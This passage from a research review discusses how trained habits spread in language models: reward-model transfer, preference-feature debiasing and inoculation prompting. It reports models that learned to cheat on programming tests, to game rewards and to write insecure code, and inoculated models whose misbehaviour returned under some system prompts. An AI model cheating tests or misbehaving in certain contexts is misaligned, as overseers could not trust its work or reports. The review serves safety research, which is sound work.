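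In Wu and Choudhury's experiments, it was mostly desirable for judgments to stay the same across kinds of text, because an answer's language or spelling shouldn't change whether its legal advice is good. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% in the experiments that moved from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% in those that moved from tidy text to ordinary internet writing.

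DIAL did less well when the task changed. Wu and Choudhury trained reward models to score short arguments and tested them on long student essays. DIAL's rankings correlated with human scores at 0.556, about the same as two simpler methods (0.562 and 0.558), while a model trained on labeled essays reached 0.855. A good essay needs qualities that can't appear in a short argument, such as organization over several pages, so labels for arguments may not contain enough information to train a model to score essays.

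A shared standard is therefore useful for qualities that improve answers in both domains, such as accuracy, but risky for length, humor and formality, where the preferred amount depends on the request. These results concern the accuracy of reward models, so they show how a shared standard can arise or help, but not how a policy's habits spread.

### Matching style to the prompt

Other remedies change what the policy learns from without changing the reward model. When developers repeatedly train a model on preferences between its own answers, small biases can build up from round to round. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* by keeping the mix of rewarded features close to that in the original human preferences.

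They first had GPT-4o infer which features, such as vividness or conciseness, explained each human choice. They then trained a classifier to predict suitable features from the prompt alone. They adjusted its predictions so that each feature appeared as often overall as in the human data, then turned the chosen features into system prompts. The policy wrote two answers under these instructions and was trained on the preferred one with DPO.

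After four rounds, a Mistral-7B model trained this way averaged 1,187 characters per answer on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 2,412 for the same training algorithm without the new method. The shorter answers also had a slightly higher length-corrected win rate, 15.2% against 14.2%.

Kim and colleagues also ran a version that assigned features at random. Its answers averaged 1,211 characters, almost as short as when features were matched to prompts, but its win rate was only 11.6%. Matching seems to have made the answers better, but something else seems to have kept them short. The short answers are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that habits spread when training rewards a style without regard to the prompt.

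The system prompts themselves may have limited how much the answers grew in length, much as the request for Spanish kept Spanish from spreading in Tan and colleagues' experiment. This is a guess, because the random version preserved some variety in what the model practiced, which could also have kept the answers short.

The method also appeared to help with safety. On a test of whether the model preferred the more harmless or honest of two given answers, accuracy rose from 47% to 73% for harmlessness and from 63% to 81% for honesty, while both fell under the usual methods. However, the answers a model prefers may differ from those it writes. Kim and colleagues also did not train on one kind of prompt and test style on another. Like the experiments with adaptive tone, their work therefore shows the value of fitting style to the request more clearly than it shows how a badly fitting style spreads.

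### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts only, is a better test of policy transfer. It uses no reward and leaves the training answers unchanged, so a change in the reward cannot explain the result.

Tan and colleagues also found that an instruction added during training limited the spread of a behavior without removing it from the task being trained. They trained models to write insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without the instruction, these models still wrote insecure code, but they gave far fewer harmful answers on other subjects than models trained without it.

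In another experiment, half of the training answers to mathematics questions were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered about 60% of general chat prompts in Spanish and the rest in French. When the team added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts for the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. Researchers could use the same design to test elaboration by adding a request for rich detail to the story prompts only and checking whether the factual answers stayed plain.

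Some of the results support the view that training shapes general traits. The instruction about malice also reduced misbehavior after training on reward hacking, and even after training on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Although these tastes aren't malicious, Tan and colleagues suggest that the model represents such answers as ill-intentioned, and that the instruction accounts for the apparent intent. If so, the odd tastes and the harmful answers shared a trait, at least in the model's representation of them.

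Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same technique independently. To stop a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, for example, they changed the training prompts to request code that passes only the supplied tests. In four settings, the model learned less of the unwanted behavior without losing much of the intended skill. Instructions that brought out the behavior more strongly before training were better at preventing the model from learning it. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation that training puts less pressure on the model to change in general when the prompt makes the behavior expected.

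A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that a model may show less of anything it learned under a distinctive instruction once that instruction is gone. The forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven setups and warns that this mismatch between training and testing can mislead researchers. The mismatch could weaken wanted habits as well as unwanted ones. It can't explain the whole effect, because Tan and colleagues' placebo instruction created a similar mismatch and did not prevent the wider misbehavior.

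Inoculation may also hide the unwanted behavior rather than remove it. Adding the instruction about malice reduces misbehavior on standard tests, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated this way misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could bring the misbehavior back. In the two-weight model, inoculation seems to move much of the change from the shared weight to the context-dependent weight, but more contexts activate that weight than developers intended.

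Both inoculation studies used supervised fine-tuning, so they are stronger evidence about how imitated habits spread than about how rewarded ones do. Tan and colleagues cite work by Ariana Azarbal and others that found a similar technique effective against gaming the reward in reinforcement learning. In that setting, the instruction also makes the model produce the unwanted behavior more often during training, which gives the reward more chances to reinforce it.

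### What separating habits can cost

Inoculation is useful only if the model keeps its new skills once the instruction is removed. In a preliminary experiment, researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on two tasks at once, each with its own answer style. For example, the model might learn to answer a lookup puzzle in bold and questions about recent events in plain text. The researchers then asked for the opposite style and measured how much of the skill remained.

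On these two simple tasks, nearly all of it did, whether the styles were bold and plain or hedged and confident. Reasoning was different. A model that had learned to reason step by step about recent events increasingly depended on doing so and did worse when asked to answer directly.

Skills also transferred less well on chess puzzles, the hardest task. Accuracy fell substantially when the model had to answer in the untrained manner, even if that only meant leaving out the bold type. Late in training, after about 5,000 steps, accuracy in the untrained manner began to decline. Chess answers were also longer than answers to the other tasks, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the weaker transfer. If the result holds for harder work in general, a model that learned to program under an instruction to cheat might program less well without that instruction.

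The experiment also gave some evidence that style stays close to the task. In some runs, the model increasingly ignored requests for the other style and kept the one it had practiced on that task. This would be a serious failure of inoculation if the behavior were cheating, because the model would keep cheating at programming regardless of the prompt. With elaboration, developers may want this result, since a model trained on detailed stories and plain factual answers would keep the two styles apart. But in this experiment, training on each task worked against the other task's style. A model trained only on stories would have no such pressure to keep its factual answers plain.
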